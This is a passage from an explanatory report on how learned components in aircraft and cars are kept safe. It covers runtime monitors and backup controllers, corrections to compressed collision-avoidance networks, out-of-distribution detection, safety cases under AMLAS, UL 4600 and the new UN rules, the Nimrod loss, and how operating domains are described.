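Still, the model cannot be arbitrarily bad. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and Hobbs and colleagues also expect some confidence in the primary controller. A model that constantly triggers a switch to the backup will eventually do so in a situation the backup cannot handle.

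### A rescue over Arizona

The best-known deployed example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

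The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Its only manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, which engineers could check in advance. Its operation doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving.

The developers of the collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would have pulled up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

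The complex function in this example is a human pilot. The rescue is strong evidence that a simple monitor can contain a controller nobody can verify, but a trained pilot rarely needs rescuing. Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 percent. If this means that one rescue in fifty fails, it is excellent for a pilot who passes out once in a career, but with a network that needed rescuing every week, the same system would fail about once a year.

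Learned controllers have also flown. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from its design model. A human safety pilot served as the backup. This suits a test programme but does not show that an automatic backup would have been enough.

### Correcting a network entry by entry

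Engineers can do better than limit the damage when a network compresses the tables of ACAS Xu or its relatives in the ACAS X family. These networks get some entries wrong, and proving selected properties does not remove the errors. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that an early set of networks was unsafe when analysed together with the motion of the aircraft.

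Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a design that corrects every wrong answer the networks give on the table. They train the networks on the whole table, then check their answers against every entry. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the correct advice in a small second table, the Safety Net. In flight, the system checks the Safety Net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. If a network got 4 of 1,000 entries wrong, the Safety Net would store the correct advice for those 4, and the combined system would be right on all 1,000.

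The group at the German Aerospace Center tested this on two simplified open-source systems, one that advises on turning and another on climbing or descending.

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

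Both combinations fit in the 512 megabytes of memory on the newest versions of one flight management computer. The networks do not have to generalise, because the table contains every input they will ever receive. The group therefore has no reason to separate training data from test data as usual, and it encourages the networks to memorise. EASA's generalisation gap is zero on the table however good or bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a longer list of corrections.

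This exactness holds only for the situations in the table. Before the lookup, the system rounds each real situation to the nearest listed one. The turning system lists times to closest approach of 30 and 40 seconds but none in between, so it treats 36 seconds as 40. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes the same rounding so that engineers can check every possible input. The original system instead interpolates between neighbouring table entries, so the compressed system can give different advice for situations between them. An earlier Safety Net from 2021 proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach.

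The full ACAS X would also be much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the full ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 in the simplified turning system, which fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. They present their result as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

The runway detector has no table of right answers, so its safeguards have to recognise trouble without knowing the correct one.

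### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

The brake monitor and Auto GCAS compare physical quantities with limits that engineers can derive from the laws of motion. A misplaced runway box may break no such limit, since the position calculated from it can be plausible. Developers of perception systems therefore also use out-of-distribution detection, in which a monitor checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. If the runway detector's training data included no snow, the monitor should raise an alarm over a snow-covered airfield.

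Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* why out-of-distribution detection is more than a check on the operational domain. A car developed for Europe might encounter a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its domain. It might also encounter a European sign that the model failed to learn, either because the sign was too rare in the training images or because of how developers set up the training. The European sign is inside the domain, so a monitor that only compared location and weather with the domain's written limits would miss the problem.

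The National Academies consider this kind of detection useful but never perfect, because of how networks learn. A network represents only the aspects of an image that helped with its training task. Suppose the runway detector learned to tell runways from fields and forests by their long, pale, straight edges. A motorway has the same edges, so the network may represent the two almost identically. A monitor that relies on this representation would then not flag the motorway as unfamiliar, even when the detector makes the dangerous mistake of identifying it as a runway.

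Measuring the monitor's accuracy is also difficult. Testers can withhold some unusual objects from training and count how many the monitor flags, but the result predicts performance in service only if the unusual objects encountered there resemble the ones in the test. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. A monitor that flags 95 percent of the unusual objects in a test could therefore flag a much smaller share in service.

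### Ten thousand hours with a good monitor

Even if the 95 percent figure were reliable, considerable risk would remain. Suppose a system operates for 10,000 hours and is outside its domain for 100 of them. If its monitor misses 5 percent of those hours and falsely flags 2 percent of the rest, it misses 5 hours and falsely flags 198.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
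| Hours inside the domain | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

About two-thirds of the alarms, 198 of 293, are false. A pilot who learns this from experience may start to ignore them, as the F-16 pilot predicted. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase missed hours.

The danger comes from the five missed hours. If each carries a 1 percent chance of a serious failure, the expected number of failures is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 in 10,000 hours, or five in a million hours. Aviation usually allows at most one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million and one catastrophic failure per billion. The system would meet the limit for major failures, which correspond to level C, but its failure rate would be 50 times the limit for hazardous failures and 5,000 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

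The monitor's designers would have to cut its miss rate from 5 percent to 0.001 percent to reach one in a billion through the monitor alone. No credible test could show that, given how little anyone knows about future novel conditions. Keeping the system inside its domain is often easier. If the airline cut the 100 hours to one by using weather reports to prevent pilots from switching the system on in unsuitable conditions, the failure rate would fall to five in 100 million. That would meet the limit for hazardous failures without improving the monitor. The true rate would be higher, however, because this calculation leaves out errors inside the domain.

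### When the monitor is learned too

One objection is that a monitor for a camera often needs machine learning itself. The National Academies give the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm the road, but recognising fog may require computer vision, which also makes errors. If the monitor misjudges fog on the same images that confuse the detector, the two fail together, like the pair of obstacle detectors. The monitor would also need the same assurance level as the function it protects, so at level A the developers would still have a learned component they cannot certify.

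One reply is to build the monitor on a different principle. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry faces a similar problem with software faults shared by all identical copies, and that its established defence is diversity of design. In a car, a radar or laser sensor can measure the distance to a solid object without having to classify it as a pedestrian. Perception Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites as a predecessor, is a proposed protection of this kind against faulty obstacle detection. For the landing system, engineers could check the camera's position estimate against satellite or inertial navigation.

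This reply works best when the safety check is simpler than the original task. Detecting whether something solid is within 22 metres, for example, is easier than identifying it and predicting what it will do next. But if the other sensor could do the original task just as well, the learned component would add little. If the camera is there because satellite navigation may be unavailable, a monitor that depends on satellite navigation will fail when the pilot needs the camera.

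Designers can also limit what the model is allowed to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that large general-purpose models help interpret a scene or propose plans without controlling the vehicle directly. Components should also report "unknown" when their assumptions no longer hold, so that later stages do not treat a guess as a fact. This limits the consequences of an error, although a component can report "unknown" only if it detects that its assumptions have failed.

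### Systems that cannot simply stop

The other main objection is that switching to a backup helps only if a safe backup exists. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car or a helicopter can usually come to rest, while an ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving but can circle. A spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Each of these states has limits. An aeroplane can circle only while its fuel lasts, and a stopped car can itself be a hazard, like the robotaxis that blocked an intersection.

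The landing system has a good backup for most of the approach, because the pilot can abandon the landing and climb away. Closer to the ground, the pilot has less time to notice a wrong position and respond, and an aircraft short of fuel may not get another attempt. On the single-pilot aircraft that motivated the design, pilot takeover cannot be the only safeguard.

A risky backup also makes false alarms a safety problem. In the 10,000-hour example, suppose each hour with an alarm triggers one switch to the backup, and the backup fails seriously once in 1,000 switches. The 293 alarms would then cause about 0.29 serious failures, nearly six times as many as the 0.05 from the missed hours. Most of those failures would follow false alarms, when the model was working inside its domain and the switch was unnecessary.

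Advocates have a partial reply when a backup exists but is too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation. They prove that the arrangement is safe, and in one case study neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. Like any such proof, theirs depends on a correct model of how the aircraft move, and the method cannot create a safe option where none exists.

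Developers therefore need to decide early what the system will fall back on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls for the concept of operations to include scenarios in which the system is outside its design conditions, along with its fallback measures. If developers cannot identify a fallback for the last seconds of a landing, the safety argument for those seconds cannot rely on containment.

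### Functions that suit containment

Containment works when checking a result is much easier than producing it, the check uses information that does not share the model's weaknesses, and a safe state stays available long enough for the system to reach it. Whether these conditions hold depends more on the model's task than on the size of its network.

| Function | Independent check | Backup | Suitability |
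|---|---|---|---|
| Learned autopilot at cruising height | Speed, attitude and height from certified instruments | Conventional autopilot | Good |
| Cargo drone over empty land | Position compared with a permitted area | End the flight inside the area | Good |
| Compressed collision-avoidance table | Stored list of every wrong entry | Correct entry from the table | Exact on the table's grid |
| Obstacle detection in a slow vehicle | Distance from a radar or laser sensor | Brake to a stop | Good for solid objects in range |
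| Runway detection early in the approach | Position from other navigation equipment | Climb away | Good while that equipment works |
| Runway detection just before touchdown | The same, with little time to act | Possibly none | Poor |

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center cargo drone project in which crossing a boundary ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Containment is easy there because the safety requirement is a line on a map. For most perception tasks, the monitor's limits have to come from a description of the operating domain, and a condition missing from that description will not trigger an alarm.

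## The case for a safety argument kept up to date in operation

An authority that writes a list of objectives or tests in advance can include only what it thinks of, and the limits in a runtime monitor have the same weakness. Some safety engineers therefore doubt that any fixed checklist can suit learned systems. They would have the developer argue why each system is safe enough, and keep checking that argument for as long as the system is in use. The argument and its evidence make up the safety case, which applies only to a stated use in a stated environment.

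Safety cases are older than machine learning. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. ISO 26262 already requires one for the electronics in ordinary cars, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) explains that safety cases appeal to regulators of new technology because a developer can use an unusual way of assuring safety but still has to give the regulator a full record to examine.

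This approach can be combined with the others. Its evidence can include records from the W-shaped process, tests of the finished model and checks of the model's runtime monitors. The safety case adds an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

### A small argument about a pedestrian detector

Safety engineers build these arguments from a few elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these.

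The car from the contract example, which needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, could have a safety case that includes this fragment:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops in time for pedestrians in its path |
| Argument | It stops in time if the detector reports each pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead and the brakes work |
| Claim about the detector | It reports too late in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters |
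| Evidence for that claim | 30,000 randomly chosen test encounters with no late report |
| Evidence about the brakes | Stopping distances measured on a track |

The number of tests is adequate, since a detector that reported late more often than 1 time in 10,000 would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 30,000. But a reviewer can still attack the fragment in three ways, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish in their work on "eliminative argumentation":

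- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. A pedestrian can step out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, and no detector could have reported that person at 25 metres.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The people who labelled the images may have overlooked half-hidden pedestrians, so the test would not have counted late reports of them.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. If the team filmed every encounter in summer, the result says little about people in winter coats carrying umbrellas.

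The developer has to answer each question, perhaps by slowing the car beside parked vehicles, having a second team relabel a sample of the images, and filming again in January. Any remaining doubt stays in the safety case for the reviewer to judge. A plain test report would have shown the same 30,000 successes without raising these questions.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York turned this way of arguing into a method for learned components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. Each of its six stages has a template argument that the developer completes with project evidence.

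| Stage | What the developer has to argue | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component has the right safety requirements from the system | It must report pedestrians at 25 metres or more |
| Safety requirements | The requirements for the model capture that need | Limits on missed people and misplaced boxes, in all permitted light and for all postures |
| Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Enough images of children, wheelchair users and partly hidden people |
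| Model learning | The team chose and trained the model sensibly | A log of the models the team tried and why it rejected them |
| Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | Miss rates for each kind of scene, measured by someone else |
| Deployment | The model still meets them inside the system | Tests with the car's own camera, computer and brakes |

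Most of this work also appears in EASA's learning assurance. EASA decides how much is enough by listing objectives for each assurance level, while AMLAS leaves that decision to the developer, who must justify it. If the developer uses 500 images of wheelchair users, the safety case must explain why 500 is enough, and a reviewer may reject the explanation.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. It starts from requirements that a hazard analysis such as STPA has produced, and it cannot correct a mistake in them. The University of York (2022) has published companion guidance, SACE, for the whole autonomous system.

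Markus Borg and colleagues published a full worked example, with code and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023). SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and its safety case follows all six stages of AMLAS. It includes an out-of-distribution detector to stop the car from braking for objects that only resemble people. The example shows that a small team can complete the method and that outsiders can check the result. But SMIRK has run only in a simulator, under a narrow set of conditions, so nobody has compared its safety case with experience on real roads.

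### UL 4600 and indicators that test the argument

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies the same idea to complete vehicles that drive without human supervision. The National Academies cite it as a good example because the safety case must document design decisions, risk assessments and test procedures, and evolves with the product.

UL 4600 contains long lists of subjects that a safety case has to address, including hazards that earlier developers overlooked. Some subjects are mandatory, and a developer can leave out others only by explaining why they do not apply. The lists form a checklist of questions, and an assessor independent of the developer has to examine the answers. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular road test.

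The standard also requires safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, distinguishes these from ordinary performance figures because each has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt.

For the pedestrian detector, the developer could use radar recordings to find pedestrians whom the camera didn't report until they were closer than 25 metres. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 pedestrians a day, or 60,000 in 30 days. If the claim of at most 1 late report in 10,000 is true, the developer should expect no more than about 6 late reports in those 30 days. Fifteen would be strong evidence against the claim, since a detector exactly at the limit would produce 15 or more in only about 1 month in 700. The developer could then investigate before a collision happened.

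An indicator like this is useful only if it precedes accidents. The European Commission tested two candidates on recordings from human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. One of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time. That is good for such a simple measure, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false. Automated cars may also crash in situations that human drivers handle easily.

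### Where the law asks for a safety case

AMLAS and UL 4600 are voluntary, but regulators have begun to require similar safety arguments. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that each system is free from unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime and to report data from its use.

The United Nations vehicle standards forum in Geneva has since gone further, approving two sets of rules on automated driving systems, with the same technical content, on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the EU and Japan. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and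 Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes rules under that agreement as non-binding templates that each country can choose whether to adopt.

Under both texts, manufacturers must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, monitor vehicles in service, and report serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and notes that the text contains no numerical performance requirements.

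Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the United Nations' (2026) notification on 30 July. The global technical regulation has been on the UN's register since June, when twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). China is now writing mandatory national standards that build on it (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is instead revising its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027.

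The UN rules do not yet settle some of the hardest questions about machine learning. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider systems in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system crashed. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029.

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government must monitor how such vehicles perform in general. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. Most of the detailed rules are still to come, and the government has been aiming for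 the second half of 2027. The government consulted on draft principles in 2026. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supported the draft, which is meant to guide ongoing assessment as well as the original authorisation.

Keeping a safety argument true also depends on people who never see it. For instance, the argument may assume that a vehicle's cameras are correctly aligned, but a garage could misalign one while replacing a windscreen. After Members of Parliament debated the subject in November, the motor industry's professional body asked for mandatory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

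### The outer loop

Monitoring achieves little if developers cannot act on what they find. The National Academies conclude in Finding 3-3 of their report that many safety-critical systems with learned parts need an "outer loop", in which developers characterise anything new the system meets, collect data on it, retrain the model and extend the system to handle it.

Suppose a new type of electric scooter appears in a city. The developers collect separate sets of scooter images for training and testing, then retrain the detector, which stays frozen between releases. They may also have to change how the car plans its path, because the scooter accelerates faster than a bicycle. The National Academies stress that this can happen while the car is inside its operational domain, so the loop is needed even if the car stays within the approved streets and weather.

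The loop begins only if someone or something notices the scooter. If the detector confidently labels it a bicycle, it won't trigger a novelty alarm. Developers therefore need other signals, such as sudden braking, disagreements between camera and radar, and reports from the public. Regulators can collect some of this information across companies. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew its mandatory incident-reporting programme for three years, with simpler requirements focused on safety-critical information. Simpler reports cost companies less, but incident reports of any kind omit misses that cause no harm.

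### Which evidence survives a model update

Each turn of the loop produces a new model, and the developer has to decide how much of the old safety case still applies. If the team retrains the pedestrian detector with extra images but keeps its architecture, its purpose and its operating conditions, the evidence might divide like this:

| Evidence | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and stopping distances | Still valid |
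| Records and labels for the old images | Still valid, but the new images need the same checks |
| Calculation time on the car's computer | Mostly valid, because the number of calculations is the same |
| Tests of a radar-based safety monitor | Still valid if the monitor takes nothing from the model |
| Miss rates | The team has to measure them again |
| Proofs of robustness | The team has to repeat them, because they concern particular weights |
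| Service record of the old model | Still informative about the streets, but only weak evidence about the new model |

An updated model can score better overall and still invalidate claims made for the old one. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new detector might have fixed 50 of the old misses and introduced 30 new ones. If most of those 30 are wheelchair users, the update has made the car more dangerous for them. The developer therefore needs to compare the two models separately for each kind of pedestrian and scene. This fits the National Academies' Finding 3-8, which calls for learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain.

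The loop also uses up test data. Once the team has trained on the scenes where the old detector failed, the team needs fresh examples of the same problem to test the new one.

Repeating everything after every update would be slow and might discourage developers from fixing known faults. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN group that authorities should oversee how a company manages its data, models and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not need to approve the model again after each update. The proposal would speed up repairs, but it moves the authority's attention from the model back to the process, so it faces the same objection as learning assurance.

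*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests the more modest improvement of giving specifications and contracts version numbers and updating them along with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation. A reviewer could then see which claims rest on results from an older model.

### Military systems in service

In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades but may need to update the AI models on board within days or hours. The paper calls for researchers to demonstrate, between 2027 and 2029, incremental certification that would reassess only what an update has changed, which is still a research goal.

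The US Defense Department issued a guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. It treats testing as continuous, starting with the data and the model, moving on to the integrated system and its operators, and carrying on after the system enters service. This is close to the outer loop, although the guidebook does not itself require a programme to do all of it.

Three months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent testing office by about half. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, kept 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and lost its contractor support. Hegseth said the office had duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the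 trials themselves, so the cut did not end testing. But keeping a safety argument current requires more review over a system's life, and the cut left fewer people outside the programmes to do it.

### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger came from modifications made decades earlier, and the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, should have identified it.

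Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 findings. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the task was finished.

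In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead. This bias seems at least as great a risk for learned systems, because a developer whose cars have driven for a year without a serious crash may also come to believe that they are safe.

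Safety cases are also hard to audit. Each one has its own structure, may run to thousands of pages, and can rest on reasoning that only the developer's specialists understand. The UN rules make this harder by setting no numerical threshold, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient decision would then apply in other countries. American car makers raised a related complaint about the draft through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which asked for requirements that are "clear and objective" and for safety case rules that fit the US system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Guidance on how to structure and assess the safety case went to the UN forum in November (GlobalAutoRegs). It should reduce the differences without removing the need for judgement.

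### Looking for reasons to reject the case

Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

Most defenders also rely on independent checks. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, and the National Academies want a separate team to specify and collect its own test data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement among them would be a sign that the requirements are valid. This is a better safeguard than having a second team read the first team's document, because readers can easily share its assumptions.

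However, a formally independent assessor may not challenge the safety argument. The defence company QinetiQ was the Nimrod project's independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's work. An assessor also needs time, technical knowledge and the power to refuse approval.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a stricter form of argument. Each step should be deductively valid, so that the claim must be true if the statements supporting it are true. Developers then have to state any doubt as a separate claim instead of hiding it in a loose step. They also have to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved them. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

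Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a detector passes 1,000 pedestrian encounters without a late report. A detector that reports late 1 time in 10,000 would pass about 90 percent of the time, but one that reports late ten times as often would still pass 37 percent of the time. The result is only about 2.5 times as likely from the better detector, so it should not change a reviewer's mind much. With 10,000 encounters and no late report, it would be about 8,000 times as likely. Requiring this comparison makes it harder to pad a safety case with evidence that would have looked the same if the claim were false.

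Recording defeaters directly addresses confirmation bias, and it would have exposed the Nimrod's open hazards. It helps less with unknown failures of a learned model, because people can record only the defeaters they think of. Nobody has yet shown in a controlled comparison that systems approved with Assurance 2.0 have fewer accidents.

### Who bears the risk of learning in service

Even an honest, well-reviewed safety case leaves some faults to be discovered in operation, often when they harm people who never agreed to take the risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company could correct this fault after her death.

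If a fleet meets the new scooter 200 times a day and misses it 1 percent of the time, it misses two a day. If the outer loop takes 60 days from the first sighting to the new release, there will be 120 misses before the release. Most may cause no harm, but scooter riders bear the risk while the company gains the data.

The National Academies respond that manufacturers should demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use, rather than waiting for investigations after accidents. They also recommend review boards, like those that oversee research on human subjects, to examine a deployment plan in advance and again as it changes. Local authorities can play a similar role. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) sets out criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, accessibility and how the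 vehicles interact with emergency services.

Developers can also limit the harm while they learn. In the scooter example, halving the fleet would halve the expected misses, and keeping the cars off streets where scooters are common could prevent most of them. The safety case could commit the developer to such restrictions as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, instead of allowing normal service to continue until the new model is ready.

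## Can the concept of operations and operating domain be written down completely?

All five approaches depend on someone describing where the system will operate and how people will use it. A safety case applies only to a stated environment, learning assurance compares the data with the component ODD, and a runtime monitor needs defined limits to check against. If the description omits wet leaves on the camera, a developer could complete all of this work without considering them. Such conditions belong in the concept of operations and the operating domain, and engineers disagree about whether these descriptions can ever be complete.

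### What a ConOps contains

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard on writing requirements, provides an outline for this kind of document. The developer describes the current system and why it needs to change, then the proposed system, scenarios of its use, and how it would affect the organisation. The standard calls this document an "operational concept" and uses "concept of operations" for an organisation's broader plans. EASA uses "ConOps" for the document covering a single system.

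Three of EASA's objectives set out what an applicant has to document. The examples apply them to the runway landing system.

| Objective | What the applicant documents | For the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | Every user's role, responsibilities and assumed training | One pilot, who has practised approaches on which the system gives no position |
| CO-02 | Each user's goals and main tasks | Land on the chosen runway or abandon the approach |
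| CO-04 | The ConOps, including who does what, the operational domain, limits and assumptions | The system calculates the position and the pilot decides whether to continue, in clear daylight |

EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions in response to a triggering event, and it wants applicants to include scenarios in which the system performs badly. For the landing system, one trigger could be the detector losing the runway a nautical mile out. The scenario would describe how the pilot notices and what the pilot does next. Under a related objective, CO-05, users take part in planning, design and testing, where they can point out events the engineers have missed.

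The division of tasks also affects how EASA classifies the system. If the landing system only displays the aircraft's position, it is Level 1A. If the autopilot acts on that position, the system is Level 2A when the pilot can override every action and Level 3A when the pilot can step in only after an alert. Because the level helps determine which objectives apply, a company that overestimates how well a pilot can supervise the system may also do too little assurance work.

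The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has drafted a code for autonomous ships that requires similar documents. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and plans for a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. Designers must describe the ship's operation in a ConOps and define an "operational envelope", the conditions and capabilities within which its automated functions work. They must also provide fallback states for when the ship cannot stay inside the envelope. Control may pass from a crew on board to operators ashore during a voyage, so the ConOps has to make clear who is in control at each stage. The code is goal-based and does not give designers a method for proving that the envelope is complete.

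### Following one system from ConOps to component

Friedrich Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center work through EASA's objectives for a real design, PYCASX, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. PYCASX is a research version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, with separate networks for climb and descent advice and for turning advice.

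| Step | What it added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ConOps | Purpose, users and basic conditions | Last-resort advice to pilots in European class C airspace, where both aircraft broadcast their positions |
| Operational domain | 37 entries, most with a permitted range | Altitudes of 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots, no adverse weather |
| Functional breakdown | Which functions use machine learning | Networks choose the advice, while conventional parts locate the other aircraft and alert the pilot |
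| Component ODD | The conditions as the networks receive them | A height difference of up to 10,000 feet and up to 60 seconds until the aircraft come too close |

The climb-and-descent networks use only the difference in height between the two aircraft, not the aircraft's altitude. The domain allows each aircraft to climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, so together they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. An auditor can therefore trace the component's range back to the limits for the whole aircraft.

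Werner and colleagues also added columns for the sensor that supplies each quantity and for how its values are distributed. They compare their result with the MLEAP project's domain for a similar system. That domain had only six ranges, none of which covered the type of aircraft, so developers could have put helicopters in the training data without breaking any stated limit.

Their method fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. They left most of the distributions blank because these depend on data nobody had yet collected. They say their framework is not enough for a complete assurance case, since it covers only some of EASA's objectives.

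The published tables also contain gaps. The ConOps restricts PYCASX to European airspace, but the operational domain allows every latitude and longitude on Earth. One entry excludes "adverse conditions" without defining them, so a pilot would have to decide whether light icing counts. Werner's process includes a check that the two descriptions agree, but these gaps remained even in a small research system with few inputs.

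A deeper limitation is that the table format cannot make the permitted range of one quantity depend on another, though EASA wants the domain to account for such dependencies. Suppose a car may drive at 100 km/h on dry roads but only 60 km/h on wet ones. A table that lists speeds up to 100 km/h and both road surfaces would also permit 100 km/h on a wet road. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can express neither these dependencies nor conditions that involve time, such as a road having been wet for less than ten minutes. They suggest a formal modelling language, which would let software check the description for contradictions but would be harder for pilots to read.

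### What the description assumes about people

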